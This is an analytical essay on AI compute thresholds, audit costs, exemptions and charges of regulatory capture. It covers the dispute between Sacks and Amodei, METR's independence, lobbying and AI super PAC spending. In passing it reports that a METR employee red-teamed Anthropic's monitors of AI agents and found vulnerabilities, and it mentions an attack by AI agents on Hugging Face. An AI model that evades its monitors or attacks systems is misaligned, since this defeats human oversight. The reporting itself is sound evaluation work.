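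Ansari finds that the thresholds in the AI Act and in President Biden's order don't count the computation a model uses when it runs. The gap is serious, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if a model becomes dangerous only when it runs with a great deal of computation, only the owners of large clusters could run it that way, and governments may already be monitoring those clusters.

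Distillation can reduce training compute even further. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its parent model's performance with about 3 percent of the parent's training compute. But Epoch AI notes that distillation does not let a developer surpass existing larger models. Someone must first train a capable parent model, probably above the threshold, so the threshold can still cover the first model with a new ability while missing its distilled copies. New York's RAISE Act addresses such copies, and an Arizona bill, HB 4098, would too.

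Developers can also fine-tune or enlarge an existing model, or reuse parts of it. Whether the result stays below a threshold depends on how the law counts computing power, as the European rules on merged and modified models show.

Spreading training over many sites does not reduce the total computation. A developer that uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP across 50 small data centers still crosses the European threshold. But the training becomes harder to detect, which matters most for a treaty between countries that do not trust each other. Barnett lists several responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each would put more ordinary computer users under surveillance, and a skilled developer might still evade the internet checks.

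### Whether a cap would slow the search for better methods

Researchers need computation to test new methods, so a strict cap might slow the progress that makes the cap less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, July 2025) examined this by listing 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computation in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware where the paper gave it. Nine took a negligible amount of computation, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

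Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. The list of innovations gives these totals for other caps:

| Cap on total computation | Innovations within the cap | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 | 50 percent |
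| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 | 67 percent |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 | 81 percent |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 | 100 percent |

A cap at the draft treaty's level of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have stopped none of them. It would probably have been even looser than the table suggests, because it applies to each training run, while the table adds up all the experiments in a paper. The most valuable ideas also did not always need the most computation. The experiments that introduced the transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, while those behind the new balance between model size and data used about 10^23.

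The study could underestimate or overestimate how much computation research needs. It omits failed experiments, later large-scale tests and everything companies keep secret, so researchers used more computation than the table shows. But they had little reason to economize, and under a cap they would have looked for experiments that needed less computation. Computation per innovation was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation whose total computation can be measured will need 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow research.

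Gundlach and colleagues are more optimistic about limits. They argue that restrictions on computing could slow progress substantially, because the most important methods produce their gains only in large training runs and may look unremarkable in small ones. This is compatible with Barnett's results, since a cap could leave researchers free to invent a method but keep them from noticing its value or getting its full benefit.

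The claim that a cap also slows efficiency gains is plausible for very low caps but weak for caps of 10^24 or more, at least on past evidence. A cap makes efficiency the only legal way to build a better model, so more researchers would work on it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects that governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

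### How the line moves for small and large companies

Cheaper hardware and better methods have opposite effects on who is covered by a fixed threshold. Barnett cites an estimate that training hardware delivers about 30% more computation per dollar each year. At that rate, the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run would fall from $7 million, at Heim and Koessler's price, to about $3.2 million after three years and $1.9 million after five. A threshold that once covered only rich companies will gradually cover ordinary start-ups.

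As methods improve, capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a developer could match the original 10^25 model with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, at a cost of about $120,000 on the cheaper hardware. The threshold would exempt this developer but cover a less skilled competitor that spent $3.2 million on a model of the same quality. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that rules of this kind may steer developers toward designs that need less computation, whether or not those designs are safer.

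Raising the threshold helps the small company but makes the other problem worse. Suppose a government raises a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP after three years to spare start-ups. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model just under the new threshold would be about as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods, 270 times the original limit. The change would exempt the start-ups, but also models more powerful than any the law first covered. The export ceilings of the 1990s could rise without this problem because they only had to keep up with foreign supply.

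### Alternatives to a fixed number

The simplest remedy is regular revision. The European Commission already has this power, and Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that California's Department of Technology must assess the state's definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027. But reviewers must decide what the threshold is for, because they would need to lower it to keep covering models with the same abilities and raise it to spare smaller companies.

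Lowering the threshold automatically each year would avoid political delay, but nobody knows the right rate. If a government assumed a sixfold yearly gain and the true gain was threefold, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years. Even at the correct rate, the threshold would eventually fall low enough to cover university groups and hobbyists. Barnett thinks limits on computation would stop working altogether if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

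A government could instead define the threshold relative to the leading models, for example as a tenth of the largest known training run. This would always cover the leaders and exempt companies that fell behind. It suits new dangers, which are most likely to appear first in the most advanced models, but not known ones. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no safer after a rival's larger training run raises the threshold above it.

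A threshold tied to the largest training runs would also rise quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that these runs grow about fivefold a year, which would raise the threshold 125-fold in three years. With efficiency tripling every year as well, a model just below the new threshold would be equivalent to one trained by the old methods with 3,375 times the original threshold's computation. Regulators would also need to know how much computation the largest run used, and many companies keep such figures secret.

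Company spending is easier to check, since firms already keep accounts. Better algorithms do not directly weaken a spending threshold. Research spending can also include failed experiments, fine-tuning and computation during use, which a training total leaves out. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework both use spending to decide which developers have the heavier duties. Spending helps identify companies that can afford audits, but it is a poor way to find dangerous models. A small company might spend very little to distill or modify a leading model, while a large one could spend billions on harmless products.

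Tests of ability come closest to measuring the danger, but models reach top scores on most tests within a few years or even months, and those tests then can't distinguish stronger models. Regulators could combine many tests into one scale, as Ho and colleagues did, and keep the threshold at a fixed level of ability. But a single score hides what a model is unusually good or bad at. In their data, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. A model that is exceptional at biology could likewise fall below a general threshold.

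Like Heim and Koessler, Ansari sees training compute as only a first screen, and cites Pistillo and colleagues, who would add tests of a model's abilities and monitoring after release. This works well for large models that turn out to be harmless, because the tests can clear them. It does little about capable models below the threshold, which nobody would have to test. To find those, a government would have to set the threshold low enough to include many harmless models and keep the first test cheap.

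## How a compute limit could protect established companies

A test that is cheap for a large company can be expensive for a small one. Critics say that this is how compute limits, and the exemptions from them, end up protecting the companies already at the front. Their charge of regulatory capture usually mixes four claims, and each needs its own kind of proof:

- Leading companies ask for rules out of self-interest. To prove this, a critic would need evidence of what a company expected to gain, such as internal documents or a habit of backing only those rules that hurt its rivals.
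- Leading companies write the rules. Drafts, amendments and records of meetings can show this, whatever the companies' motives.
- The rules keep rivals out. This can be true of a rule that no company wanted, so the proof lies in costs and in the number of new competitors.
- The regulator later comes under the industry's influence. Only years of decisions, appointments and enforcement can show this, so nobody can yet prove it of an agency that does not exist.

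A company may misjudge the effects of a rule it wants for selfish reasons, and a rule that a company asks for honestly may still ruin its competitors.

### Why a company might want regulation

In his classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This departed from the older view that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. A government can give companies money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. In return, the industry offers politicians votes and campaign funds. A few companies share the benefits, so each has good reason to fight for them, while millions of customers each lose too little to notice.

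In Stigler's terms, a license to train large models keeps out new competitors, and a restriction on open-weight models holds back a substitute. But he also observed that small companies often have more influence in politics than in the market, so they gain more from regulation than their size would suggest. The exemptions for small firms in most American AI bills fit this observation, as does Mistral's political success in Europe in 2023. Stigler's theory explains why an industry seeks protection better than it predicts which companies will get it.

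Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how selfish and sincere supporters of a rule can help each other. Baptists wanted liquor stores to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same law because it removed their legal competition for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it, and the bootleggers did not have to argue for it in public.

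Yandle's comparison fits AI less neatly because one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Its staff may sincerely fear their own technology and still profit from a rule that restrains it. A bootlegger's profit also doesn't make a law bad, since Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness. Yandle's account is most useful for examining the details of a law, where the safest version may differ from the most profitable one.

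Steven Salop and David Scheffman added the economics in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that makes its own work more expensive, provided that its rivals suffer more. At constant sales:

gain per customer = rise in price − rise in the company's own cost

Suppose a rule adds $1 to the leader's cost of serving a customer and $4 to its rivals' cost, and the rivals raise their prices by $3. The leader can then raise its own price by $3 and earn $2 more per customer, even if its rivals stay in business.

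An audit differs from this example because it costs about the same no matter how many customers a company has, so it has little direct effect on prices. It helps the leading company mainly if it causes a smaller company to leave the market or never enter it.

### What a $5 million audit costs a large and a small company

Take an invented but plausible figure of $5 million a year for an outside audit, or $15 million over three years. The last column applies the FRONTIER Act's test for a yearly audit, assuming that the two larger companies also meet its revenue condition:

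| AI budget over three years | Share spent on audits if everyone must pay | Share with the size exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 50 percent | None |
| $1 billion | 1.5 percent | 1.5 percent |
| $10 billion | 0.15 percent | 0.15 percent |

If every company must pay for audits, the smallest would spend half its budget on them, more than 300 times the largest company's share. Few investors would back such a company. With the exemption, the smallest company pays nothing, and the middle company's share is ten times the largest's. In practice, that gap would be narrower, because the bill requires further assessments of the very largest developers.

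The compute threshold also protects the small company for now, because 10^26 operations cost about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's price, more than twice the company's budget. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the rate Barnett cites, the price will fall to about $25 million in four years, and the size exemption will then matter much more. The company can already afford to reach the European threshold of 10^25, which costs about $7 million, and the AI Act has no size exemption from its duties for systemic risk. If those duties also cost $5 million a year, they would take half the company's current budget.

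A size exemption creates a different problem for a growing company. Suppose a developer has spent $990 million in three years and already meets the revenue condition. Spending another $10 million would end its exemption and require $15 million for the next three years of audits, bringing the cost of the expansion to $25 million. The developer might hold back, or sell itself to a larger company that already has an auditor. A sale would make the industry more concentrated, even though no official had refused the developer permission to expand.

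This is a weak incentive for a company that spends $330 million a year, since it is unlikely to give up growth to save $5 million. The incentive would be much stronger if crossing the line meant waiting months for a permit. A government could also avoid a sudden jump in cost at the line by charging a percentage of only the spending above it, and use the money to pay for audits. At 1.5 percent, a company that had spent $1.01 billion would owe $150,000.

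Some start-ups say that exemptions do not free them from the burden. An article in Lawfare describes their objection to the $500 million revenue tests in California and New York, and recommends judging such laws by companies' experience rather than by the bill's text. A small firm may still need a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, or its customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

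### How other exemptions can favor the leaders

Self-certification favors large developers, even though it appears open to everyone, because they already have the lawyers and safety testers to defend a declaration. The dispute over perjury in California's SB 1047 suggested that this advantage grows with the penalty for a false statement.

Approved status depends on a company's record, so a company that can document years of running secure data centers has an advantage over a newcomer that can only promise security. Approved companies then get chips faster, which gives them more experience to cite at the next review. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have created a similar advantage by letting officials consider an applicant's reputation.

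Outside certification depends on the few people who can test advanced models. If they have more work than they can handle, a start-up with one model may wait behind a large client that offers steady business. *Liability for misuse of models* discusses this problem with a proposal by Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy. Like the 2025 draft of California's SB 813, Ball's proposal would reward voluntary certification with legal protection, in this case from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

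Ball had cited FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers, as a successful model, but FINRA is practically a monopoly. When asked for an example with competition, he named a section of the London Stock Exchange where companies must hire an approved adviser from one of several competing firms. A monopoly can keep a newcomer waiting, and the newcomer has nowhere else to go. Competing advisers give it other options, but they have a reason to please their clients.

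David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, attacked the single-body version in August 2026. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licenses. He predicted that it would slow the whole industry and end in "pure regulatory capture". A queue would delay the leaders too, but they could keep selling their previous models while a start-up waiting to launch its first would earn nothing.

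A rule that requires developers to control how their models are used after release, as the Center for AI Policy's release permit would have done, shuts out open-weight developers of any size, because no amount of money or legal help would let them comply. This protects companies that sell access to closed models over the internet.

A compute limit on an open model would also affect every company that builds on it. Sacks made a similar argument in July 2026, though about copying rather than computation, when he objected to calling Chinese open models tainted by theft of intellectual property. He said this would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He gave as examples the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both started from a Chinese model,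 Kimi K2.5.

Open models are also a safety problem, because nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release. A sincere safety advocate and a selfish seller of closed models could therefore propose the same rule, and nobody could tell their motives from its text.

### The critics of licensing in 2023

When Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, several well-known researchers objected, for quite different reasons.

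Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called licensing "neither feasible nor effective" in the title of an essay published that June. They argued that training would keep getting cheaper, so governments could not confine capable models to a few licensed companies for long. In the meantime, they argued, licensing would concentrate the industry, and a flaw in one model could spread to the many products built on it. They preferred to strengthen society's defenses against misuse. Their argument concerns the effects of licensing and does not depend on anyone having acted in bad faith.

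Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was more worried about power. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023), he pointed out that people inside a licensed company would have the full model, while the public would get only a restricted product. He wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI and leave its development open. If AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe, his objection becomes stronger, but so does the case against releasing a model that anyone could misuse.

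Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore spreading fear of human extinction. He called the idea of licensing AI "massively, colossally dumb".

That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He warned that if they succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI".

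Ng and LeCun made claims about motives that outsiders can rarely prove. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest in the outcome, because licensing would have threatened its strategy of giving away its Llama models. This does not refute him, just as Anthropic's interests do not refute Amodei. Ng and LeCun also thought the danger of extinction was exaggerated, so their case is less persuasive to people who disagree. Narayanan, Kapoor and Howard offered arguments that people who take the danger seriously still have to answer.

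According to PJ Media, the investor Marc Andreessen later said that Biden administration officials had told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" working closely with the government, and that he should not fund AI start-ups. If his account is accurate, officials may want a concentrated industry even if no company asks for one, because a few companies are easier to supervise. But this is one man's account, which he admits is partly a paraphrase, and he invests in start-ups.

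These critics were all responding to proposals that would have let the government decide who could build AI. Their arguments are weaker against a law like California's SB 53, which does not require developers to get permission.

### Sacks's answer to Amodei and Altman

Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025. Amodei replied that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers and that harming them would make no sense for the company, according to an Indonesian-language MEXC report, *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on Claude, but it doesn't address those that train competing models.

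The argument resumed in 2026. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that he wanted to lock in Anthropic's dominance. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to slow down together and for outside evaluators to verify the slowdown. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Elon Musk, who leads rival xAI, wrote "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports.

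Sacks answered on September 13 in a post that Townhall (2026) reprints, telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He argued that their companies had "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" and so could slow down without anyone's permission. He also said slowing down would be good business, because customers avoid unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits. If they instead demanded their preferred regulations first, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

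The claim of a duopoly was debatable and soon became harder to defend. Freedom Bunker reports that in November, Google claimed first place for its latest Gemini 4 model on an independent index of coding agents.

Sacks also told the two men to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Amodei had asked for less, a "narrow waiver" covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile article in The American Conservative. The legal obstacle is also real. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had said in April that he did not want AI companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*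 (2026).

Sacks is right that no antitrust rule stops a company from slowing down alone. But that company may lose its lead to a less careful rival, which is why Amodei wants an agreement. A cartel also needs an agreement, and inspections to catch members who cheat. Companies can exchange accident reports or testing methods without restricting what customers can buy, but agreeing on how fast to improve their products does restrict it. An antitrust waiver for that purpose would therefore need far stronger justification, and the government would have to set the limits itself.

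*The American Conservative* describes how such a pact might save AI companies money even if it kept no competitors out. The companies spend enormous sums to stay ahead of one another, and a joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear of falling behind. This would help OpenAI, whose losses were growing. The argument is less convincing for Anthropic, which had two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). A limit on the pace of improvement would also bind the leaders first. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* notes that a slowdown could let rivals narrow Anthropic's lead.

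Sacks accused the companies of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability". That would be a fair objection to Ball's proposal, which offers protection from lawsuits in return for certification, but not to Amodei's November plan, which opposed such protection. Amodei may have been responding to this criticism, since his September essay did not discuss product liability, according to a Townhall column by Erick Erickson (who says that Anthropic's Claude wrote nearly all of the column).

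Anthropic has also done part of what Sacks demanded. It delayed the training of its next model and also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, *Freedom Bunker* reports. It acted without waiting for Congress but kept asking for a law. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei explaining that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

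### Whether METR is independent

Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator. Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The people involved have confirmed some of the ties that critics allege, but not all of them.

METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it receives a large amount of free access to their models. It also says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. That rule appears to have changed. In an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder Beth Barnes said it was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

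METR has an indirect tie to investors in Anthropic. Its list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, a charity that Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn to fund. Anthropic's announcement of its 2021 funding round names Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant.

*The American Conservative* adds that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. Open Philanthropy publicly disclosed the couple's engagement in 2017 when it announced a grant to OpenAI. The claim that Open Philanthropy funds METR is less certain. Open Philanthropy published grants in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team,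 but METR does not name it as a supporter. METR's list of supporters is incomplete, though, and includes funds that pool many donors' money.

A viral post in September 2026 alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, helped fund METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* did not verify the allegation but collected replies. Moskovitz said the shares were "entirely in our foundation" and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organization. So a foundation connected to Moskovitz gains if Anthropic's value rises, but neither statement shows that money from the shares reached METR.

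METR's staff ties to AI companies are the best documented, because METR disclosed them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. METR also employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close could not legally audit a client. But few people without such ties know how to test frontier models, so an equally strict rule for AI evaluators might exclude almost everyone qualified.

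METR still gives some reason to trust it, because it has published findings that an evaluator concerned only with pleasing Anthropic would probably have withheld. In early 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updates* reports that in March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

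Anthropic responded to doubts about evaluators by setting terms for their access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It has given six employees of the evaluator METR office space, company computers and access to internal tools. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

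None of this gives METR power over Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. These are reasons to establish evaluators' authority in law, which is the opposite of what Sacks wants.

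METR also has less financial reason than a paid evaluator to please Anthropic. Anthropic confirms that the consulting firm Accenture is another of its evaluators, and *The American Conservative* puts Accenture's fee at $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Accenture has much more to lose than METR from a report that angers Anthropic.

### Start-ups, real dangers and the market without rules

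Defenders of compute limits reply that a high threshold and a size test exempt start-ups. The audit example supports this for ordinary start-ups under the FRONTIER Act. These protections do not help a challenger rich enough to reach the threshold but much poorer than the leaders, or an open-weight developer that cannot comply with a rule about how its model is later used.

They also reply that a danger can be real even if someone profits from the warning. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, saanyaojha points out that Amodei argued for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead. He therefore did not invent the argument to protect a lead. This only weakens the suspicion, because a company in second place can still benefit from keeping out a third. Motive is a poor guide to risk in any case. Sacks himself said in 2025 that loss of control over AI was among the "legitimate things to worry about", though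 he thought people were exaggerating it far beyond the evidence. Tests and accidents, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face, can settle more of that disagreement than either side's finances can.

Finally, leaving the market alone can also protect established companies. Karpf agrees with Sacks that AI companies should not write their own rules, but wants the government to regulate them and considers a race among "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" a "recipe for the worst possible outcomes". An audit at $5 million a year would hardly change a newcomer's chances, because the cost of competing is already a far higher barrier to entry. *PJ Media*, which is suspicious of regulation, cites projections that the industry will spend roughly $700 billion to $870 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2026.

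*PJ Media* nevertheless argues that the leading companies have little protection from competition, because customers can run open-weight models themselves. Its example is Latham & Watkins, a large law firm reportedly building an AI system on its own NVIDIA servers. The firm doesn't need to train a frontier model to do this, but someone else must still be allowed to release one.

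## What the evidence says about capture

If leading AI companies use safety rules to hold back rivals, they should be asking for such rules, and the rules should keep rivals out. Letters, lobbying reports and campaign filings provide a good deal of evidence on whether the companies ask for them. There is very little evidence from AI on whether the rules keep rivals out, since most are new or never passed, so the better evidence comes from industries that governments have regulated for decades.

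### Where five companies stood on four bills

"None known" means the company has no known public position of its own, though it may belong to a trade group that took one.

| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | SB 813 (California, 2026) | FRONTIER Act (federal, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Welcomed it after enactment | Supported | Supports the outside assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill |
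| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then leaned in favor | Endorsed | None known | Supports mandatory outside audits |
| Google | Opposed | None known | None known | Supports mandatory outside audits |
| Meta | Opposed | Welcomed it after enactment | None known | None known |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Critical | None known | None known |

The 2024 letters about SB 1047 conflict with the charge that the leading AI companies wanted regulation. The bill put duties on the most expensive models, which few companies could train, yet OpenAI, Google and Meta all wrote against it. So did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI and many start-ups. Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, after legislators had adopted many of the amendments Anthropic proposed. Because the bill spared most challengers, it would have given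 the leading companies new duties and little advantage.

SB 53 required less of companies and met less resistance. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters, alongside unions and civil society groups. Two business groups opposed the bill, and three more, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless legislators amended it. The same analysis records late changes that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internally used models from public view. A co-sponsor said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. If companies asked for those changes, they were weakening a rule that applied to them, which does not keep newcomers out.

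OpenAI and Meta both praised the bill after it became law, as Matsui (2025), a California congresswoman, pointed out in a letter opposing a federal ban on state AI laws. Anthropic endorsed it beforehand, which is better evidence of what a company wanted, because a company gives up nothing by praising a law that has already passed.

OpenAI's position is the hardest to classify. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and the company fought SB 1047 a year later. In September 2026 it backed SB 813, a California law on accrediting outside assessors, and then the assessments in the FRONTIER Act. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told one of the act's sponsors that OpenAI could support the assessments, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), which relays a Politico report. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure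 that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that OpenAI did not endorse the rest of the bill.

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the very largest developers would have to hire a licensed assessor. OpenAI would be volunteering for a cost that almost none of its challengers would share, so its request for licensed assessors fits Stigler's theory less well than it first appears to. One critic, in Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, fears a shortage of assessors and asks whether a new laboratory could meet its obligations before its capital ran out. That worry would be fair if every developer needed a certificate, but it is weak here because the duty begins at $5 billion in revenue.

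The large companies have more to gain from the bill's override of state law. Opponents of the June draft made this complaint, calling the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry" in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This would also be capture, but of the opposite kind, where an industry gets weak rules instead of strict ones that only it can meet.

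Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have pursued weaker rules most openly. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reports that both treated a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as a top priority in 2025. Both also appear, with Microsoft, on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*. The same groups support Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. Granting waivers one applicant at a time could let officials favor some companies over others, which is the objection critics raise to licensing, and a company with a large Washington office is better able to apply.

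The trade groups' objections to SB 813 are more about quality than competition. The software association BSA complained in August 2026 that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for assessors. According to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the final law is voluntary, so it cannot exclude anyone directly, but customers or insurers may come to expect the certificate.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* argues more broadly that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that other groups might try to influence a central AI regulator, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers whose work AI threatens. AI's opponents could therefore capture the regulator, a possibility that the usual charge of capture omits.

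### Lobbying in Washington

AI companies used to have a small presence in Washington. The table compares federal lobbying in the first quarter of two years, using figures from Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026):

| Company | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $8.0 million | $7.1 million |
| Alphabet, with all subsidiaries | About $3.7 million | $4.1 million |
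| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.56 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1.0 million |

Andreessen Horowitz spent $650,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025 and $790,000 in the second, more than OpenAI's for-profit company in both quarters (Axios, 2025). Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 and more in the first half of that year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

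The industry as a whole spends far more. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts over 3,500 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

These totals show who can get officials' attention, but they show little about capture. On disclosure forms, companies list the subjects they lobbied on but seldom say what decisions they wanted. Meta also lobbies on social media and Alphabet on search, so neither company's total measures its interest in AI rules.

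Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls as well as safety standards and cybersecurity, and export controls fit the capture account rather well. Anthropic has long argued for strict controls, which deny chips to its Chinese competitors without restricting its own supply. This comes closer to raising rivals' costs than anything in SB 53. But there is also a serious security argument for the controls, and officials had adopted them before Anthropic was a significant lobbyist. The company clearly has an interest in the controls, but it is unclear how much it influenced them.

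### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. The table draws on Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, the tracker Citation Needed, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*:

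| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; others who remain anonymous |
| Reported funding | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on races by July 2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

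The funding figures are uncertain. In July, Citation Needed had counted only $75.8 million raised by Leading the Future's three super PACs, so the higher figure may include pledges or money for an affiliated nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors. Public First's parent organization is also a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its gifts from being spent on elections. This condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for an organization's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

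Meta separately planned to put $65 million into two super PACs for state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculates that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

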